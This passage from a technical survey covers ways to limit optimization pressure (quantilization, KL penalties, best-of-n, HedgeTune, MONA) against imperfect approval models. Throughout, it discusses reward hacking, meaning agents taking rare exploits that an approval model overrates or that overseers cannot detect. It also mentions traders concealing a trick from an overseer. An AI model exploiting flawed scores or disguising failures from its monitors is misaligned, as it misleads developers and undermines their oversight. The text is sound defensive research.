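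None of the experiments in this section used quantilization. Carey's earlier quantilization experiments used hand-written rewards to select whole runs, rather than learned scores to select individual steps.

**Early stopping.** Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps and reported the best one, so PURE's average of 49.3 already includes a form of early stopping. They could identify the best checkpoint because the benchmarks have known answers. In another run, which combined step scores with checked answers, long and repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. A developer who looked only at the saved checkpoints would have seen no warning before the collapse.

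## Task performance and the choice of how much pressure to apply

Limits on optimization pressure block actions that the reference policy rarely takes, which include both exploits and some good actions. The right limit depends on how much those good actions are worth and how badly the approval model errs, and developers usually know neither. They can estimate the limit from audited actions, derive it from an assumption about hidden harm, or aim for a fixed divergence from the reference policy.

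### What a limit gives up

If the reference policy finds a repair only once in 10,000 attempts, an agent using a 0.1-quantilizer or best-of-10 makes that repair at most 0.1% of the time, however high its approval score. With a KL penalty, a higher score can raise the probability further, but the repair has to score about 9.2β points above the alternatives before the agent makes it half the time. An equally rare exploit with the same score would become just as likely.

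Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 theory of post-training, measure this obstacle by the average number of responses the starting model must generate to produce one of the best ones. If that number is C, best-of-n misses the best responses with probability at most C/n. Under a KL penalty with a fixed reference policy, the penalty coefficient β must be roughly as small as ε for the average reward to come within ε of the maximum. A strong penalty therefore keeps the agent well short of the best policy even when the reward is accurate.

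MONA can reduce task performance even without a limit on pressure. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so a MONA agent probably would not have learned it. A limit on pressure also rules out moves that the overseer would approve of but the reference policy seldom makes. Giving up these moves brings no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but when the score is imperfect, an action that nobody understands may be either brilliant or an exploit.

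### MONA's two performance theorems

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that training on one step at a time need not lower performance if the approval is good enough. In both of their theorems, the approval for an action is the total reward that some policy μ would collect afterwards. Let $V_\mu(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under μ. The agent takes the action that maximizes

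$$r^I(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_\mu(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state.

If μ is the best possible policy, the agent's policy is optimal for the whole task. By Bellman's equation, an optimal policy then maximizes the expression in every state, so the approval already contains all the necessary planning.

If μ is an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert. At each step, the agent takes the action that would be best if the expert finished the task from there. That action is at least as good as the expert's own choice, so replacing the expert's choice with it never lowers the expected total.

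Limiting optimization pressure weakens each guarantee. Under the ideal approval, the agent's total shortfall is the sum of how much worse its action is than the best one at each step. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and at each step the best action is worth one point more than the others and has a probability of 1% under the reference policy. The unrestricted agent gains 50 points. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the best action 10% of the time and gains five points on average.

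The guarantee of matching the expert still holds if the expert is also the reference policy. A KL penalty, quantilization and best-of-n all raise the average score above the reference policy's, which is enough for the proof. The agent improves on the expert by less than it would under full optimization, however. If the reference policy is a weaker language model, the guarantee can fail. An expert who takes the best action half the time would outperform the quantilizer in the example above.

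Both theorems assume exact approval. If the approval can be wrong by up to ε for any action, the unrestricted agent can lose up to 2ε at each step. In the worked example, the approval model overrates the exploit by 13 points, so this bound gives no useful guarantee, and limiting optimization pressure is worth some loss of performance.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several practical forms of approval. In one, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves. This comes close to meeting the conditions of the expert theorem, but the agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. A prediction market could forecast even better, but its traders might notice a hidden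 trick, expect it to earn a high reward and bid up the price without telling the overseer.

Training on the next few steps instead of one can also regain performance, but it risks more hacking across steps. Performance does not always rise steadily with more steps. In a small example from the same paper, the one-step agent earns 91 points while a two-step agent earns −91, because a path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

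### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check the final answer, many developers no longer use a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for long reasoning, leaves it out because such training moves a model far from its starting point anyway. *DAPO* scores each answer 1 or −1 by comparing it with the known solution, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, removed the penalty to allow larger changes, and reports that this caused neither overoptimization nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the agent and the reference model.

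The gain from dropping the penalty varies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains need different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work best in mathematics. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that dropping it made little difference on reasoning tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without a penalty easily collapsed, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this.

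Stronger penalties have not reliably solved this instability. In *ARMOR* (2026), penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the collapse, while a coefficient of 1 prevented it but stopped the model from improving. *PrAg-PO* (2026) similarly found that a coefficient of 0.04 delayed collapse in mathematics training but substantially lowered accuracy.

A penalty can also protect abilities that the current reward doesn't measure. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained without a penalty improved at chat but became much worse at mathematics. A model trained with a modified KL penalty had similar chat scores and kept considerably more of its mathematical ability.

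Dropping the penalty makes sense to the extent that the score equals real quality. If the approval model in the worked example gave the exploit its true value of −10, a pure maximizer would achieve a real quality of 1, compared with 0.99 for a 0.1-quantilizer, 0.65 for best-of-10 and 0.15 for a KL penalty with β = 2. Every limit would then only reduce performance.

However, a checkable answer doesn't make the whole reward reliable. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes left its reasoning empty and gave only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs only repeated the tags that mark reasoning and answers. Step-level approval is usually even less exact than these rewards, because it has to predict how useful unfinished work will be.

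### The limits at their best settings

In the worked example, the best real quality is 0.11 with a KL penalty (β near 1.9), 0.66 with best-of-n (n = 22) and 0.89 with quantilization (q = 0.1). Early stopping gives 0.11 or about 0.89 depending on the type of training update. The invented numbers strongly affect these results, as the table shows for three variations:

| Version of the example | KL penalty | Best-of-n | Quantilization |
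|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| The exploit scores 1.1 instead of 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| The exploit scores 0.5 instead of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality rises gradually with the score | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The KL penalty does badly in the original version because the exploit scores three times as high as the good action. When the exploit scores only slightly higher, the penalty beats best-of-n, which depends only on how the actions rank. When the exploit scores lower than the good action, all three methods can reach or approach the maximum, and there is little need for a limit.

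Quantilization also benefits because good actions and exploits together make up exactly the top tenth of actions in the example, so q = 0.1 removes every ordinary action and nothing else. In the last row of the table, no cutoff separates good actions from ordinary ones. Each action's score is its rank from 0 to 1, and its real quality equals its score except in the top 0.1%, where it is −10. Quantilization still does best, at q ≈ 0.15, but it beats best-of-9 by only 0.05.

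The comparison also leaves out the number of samples. The 0.89 figure is for an exact quantilizer, whereas best-of-22 needs only 22 draws. With the same 22 draws, picking at random from the top two also gives 0.66. With 100 draws, picking at random from the top seven gives 0.81. Quantilization is therefore more useful when it is practical to draw many proposals.

When exploits are ten times as common, every method does harm, so the order of the methods stops mattering. A developer therefore needs to know how common exploits are before choosing a method.

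### Finding the peak on audited actions

The most direct way to choose a KL coefficient is to try several and have people judge the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, plots human ratings against the coefficient. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Each coefficient needed a separate training run and a new set of ratings.

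Best-of-n is cheaper to tune because it only selects among the reference policy's own actions. Once people have judged a sample of those actions, a developer can calculate the expected quality for every n without running the agent again. Khalaf and colleagues built a method called HedgeTune on this fact. With $Q(u)$ again the average real quality at rank $u$, the expected quality $V(n)$ of the best of n samples changes with n at the rate

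$$V'(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\Big(\frac1n+\log u\Big)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The term in brackets is negative below rank $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it, so increasing n moves probability from lower ranks to higher ones. The dividing rank is 0.905 at n = 10 and 0.990 at n = 100. When n is small, increasing it moves probability from mediocre actions to good ones. When n is large, increasing it moves probability mostly from good actions to the top-ranked ones, where exploits make up a larger share. Quality peaks at the n where the gain from better actions and the loss from more exploits cancel.

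Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with real quality proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which peaks at rank 0.923 and falls to zero at the top rank. If quality is scaled so that the best action has a quality of 1, the expected quality is 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples, and 0.27 with 100.

HedgeTune finds the peak as follows:

1. Collect a sample of the reference policy's outputs, each with an approval score and a gold score.
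2. Replace each approval score with its rank between 0 and 1.
3. Estimate $V'(n)$ from the sample, treating n as a continuous number.
4. Find the n at which the estimate is zero and round it to a whole number.

With exact data from the worked example, HedgeTune returns 21.6, which rounds to the correct n = 22. Its search assumes that quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which is not always true. If there are several, HedgeTune might return a minor peak or even a low point. Calculating the whole curve avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

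The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. The agent draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many actions and takes the highest-scoring one. If scores are uniformly distributed ranks, the chosen rank has density

$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Because μ in Best-of-Poisson need not be a whole number, a developer can adjust the pressure smoothly. The resulting policy is very close to the optimum under a KL penalty on those ranks, with at most 0.007 nats more divergence from the reference policy at the same average score. A developer can therefore try out different penalty strengths without retraining the agent. But in the worked example, Best-of-Poisson reaches only 0.65 at its best setting, about the same as best-of-n, so it is more convenient but no safer.

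Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, deliberately reversing the highest approval scores. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned sharpness improved real quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger gold model. Overoptimization was more common with fewer comparisons and with noisy labels. Tuning avoided most of the decline in real quality, and when the reward model was misleading from the start, the best choice was a single sample. In their conference presentation, they also report better results from tuning on the MMLU Pro and GPQA question sets, even with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

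The second experiment had gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, far more than people could provide for an agent's steps. HedgeTune can work with a smaller sample, but the sample must include the exploits. A developer who judges 1,000 random actions from the worked example has a 37% chance of seeing no exploit. In that case, the estimated quality never falls as n increases, and HedgeTune finds no n at which to stop.

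Developers can reduce this risk by having people judge mostly high-scoring actions. They could draw 10,000 actions, score them all and have people check 30 of the top 100. In the worked example, the check would include an exploit about 96% of the time, compared with 3% for 30 actions chosen at random. Developers then have to weight the judgments by how common each range of scores is. As with audits for early stopping, extra checks don't help if the people doing them share the approval model's mistakes.

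### Steering towards a target divergence

A developer who sets a target divergence instead of β needs a rule for adjusting β during training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, gives a simple one: after each update, β doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. This divergence is measured from the policy just before the update, so the rule limits how fast the agent changes rather than how far it ends up from the reference policy.

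*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a gentler rule, from 2019, that uses the divergence from the initial model:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.2\,e),\qquad e=\frac{D-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}}\ \text{ limited to the range from } -0.2 \text{ to } 0.2.$$

Each update can change the penalty coefficient β by at most 4%, so doubling it takes at least 18 updates. If the agent suddenly finds a high-scoring exploit, the penalty may increase too slowly.

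Newer systems use a controller that also responds to accumulated past errors and to how quickly the error is changing. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses one because the same β led to different divergences in models of different sizes. To hold the divergence at 0.15 in one run, the controller varied β between 0.05 and 7.76, with a median of 0.13. *Pixelis* (2026), a system for reasoning about images, also aims for 0.15, measured per token, and tries to keep the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20.

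A controller is most useful when nobody knows the scale of the score. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the reward comes from comparing another model before and after training. The reward's scale depends on settings the developer can't recover, so no single coefficient can suit every pair of models. The system instead adjusts the coefficient based on whether the average reward signal is positive or negative.

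Controllers that adapt the penalty can also interfere with learning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward for PPO with an adaptive penalty fell halfway through training because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

Even a controller that hits its target exactly can give poor results if the target is badly chosen. In the worked example, real quality is highest at a divergence of about 0.02 nats per step and turns negative at 0.16, so a target of 0.15 would bring it close to zero. It also matters whether the target is set per step or per token. At 0.15 nats per token, an action of 100 tokens has a budget of 15 nats, enough for the agent to always take an action that the reference policy takes once in three million times. A developer still needs audited actions, or some assumption about exploits, to choose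 the target.

### Deriving q from an assumed hidden loss

Quantilization lets a developer start from an estimate of harm instead. The guarantee derived earlier is the average approval score minus k/q, where k is the reference policy's average hidden loss. A cautious developer can choose the q that maximizes this guarantee.

Let $M$ be the score at the cutoff, and let $S$ be the sum of probability times score over the actions in the top fraction q. The guarantee is then $(S-k)/q$. Increasing q slightly adds actions that score $M$, so $S$ grows at the rate $M$. Setting the derivative of the guarantee to zero gives

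$$k=S-qM=\mathbb{E}_0\big[\max\{A(a)-M,\,0\}\big].$$

The best cutoff is therefore the score that the reference policy's actions exceed by k on average, where the excess counts as zero for actions below the cutoff. At that point $S-k=qM$, so the guaranteed quality is exactly $M$. The developer can find this cutoff using only k and the approval scores of a sample of actions.

In the worked example, k is 0.013. For a cutoff M between 0 and 1, the average excess is 0.102 − 0.1M, which equals 0.013 at M = 0.89. Only the good action and the exploit score above this cutoff, so q = 0.1, and the guarantee of 0.89 matches the agent's real quality. If k were ten times larger, at 0.13, the cutoff would be −0.028. Every action scores above that, so the agent should imitate the reference policy.

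The best q is the same for any k between 0.002 and 0.102, so a fairly rough estimate of k is enough. An estimate below 0.002 is disastrous, because the cutoff rises above 1 and leaves only the exploit. An estimate above 0.102 leads to imitation, with a real quality of 0.09. If scores are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best q is $\sqrt{2k}$, so it changes gradually with k.

When the developer applies this rule at each step with a fixed k, q adapts to the available proposals. If the proposals all have similar scores, selecting among them can gain little approval, so the agent imitates the reference policy. A fixed divergence budget would still push the agent towards the highest score.

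The average loss in an audit is a poor estimate of k, because it will be close to zero if the audit misses a rare exploit. It is safer to multiply the highest plausible frequency of exploits by the largest plausible loss. For example, if 3,000 clean checks put the frequency below 0.1% and the approval model can overrate an action by at most 13 points, exploits add at most 0.013 to k. A real developer may have no such limit on the loss, and smaller, more common errors also add to k.

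### Choosing a limit when hacking goes unseen

Farquhar and colleagues object that an agent's distance from its initial policy has no direct connection to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. For example, writing a code comment in verse could add many nats of divergence and do no harm, while leaving one safety option off a routine command could add almost none and delete a database. They also say the right strength is hard to judge when the overseer can't detect hacking. For quantilization, they see the same difficulty in choosing both the fraction and the distribution to sample from.

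A penalty leaves the flaws in the score, so *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends correcting the score for possible errors before optimizing it.

These objections are strongest against KL penalties and early stopping. A limit on density ratios keeps expected harm within a known multiple of the reference policy's, though it doesn't identify dangerous actions either. To use this bound, the developer needs a good estimate of the reference policy's expected harm. The developer can get one when harm comes to light later, for instance in incident reports, even if no overseer would have noticed it in the action itself.

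A developer can also account for danger, which distance does not measure, by using a different k for each kind of action. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rule then gives q = 0.1 for text edits with k = 0.005 and q = 0.4 for database changes with k = 0.08. For any action with k of 0.5 or more, such as sending a large payment, the agent should imitate the reference policy or ask a person. The developer has to classify actions without relying on the approval score.

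The choice of k can also depend on the approval model's uncertainty. At each step, the agent could score its proposals with several approval models and raise k above its usual value when they disagree. Selection would then be weaker when only one model overrates an exploit. Agreement would not justify lowering k below its usual value, because the models could all share the same error.

MONA requires a similar judgment about step size. Farquhar and colleagues say that steps must be safely smaller than any single action with which the agent could do unacceptable damage, but that the right size is uncertain for very capable agents. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they would try better monitoring first. They would use it when even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitors to catch every one. Developers in that situation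 can't use audits to find the pressure at which quality peaks, so they can only base a limit on an assumption about how rarely the reference policy does harm.
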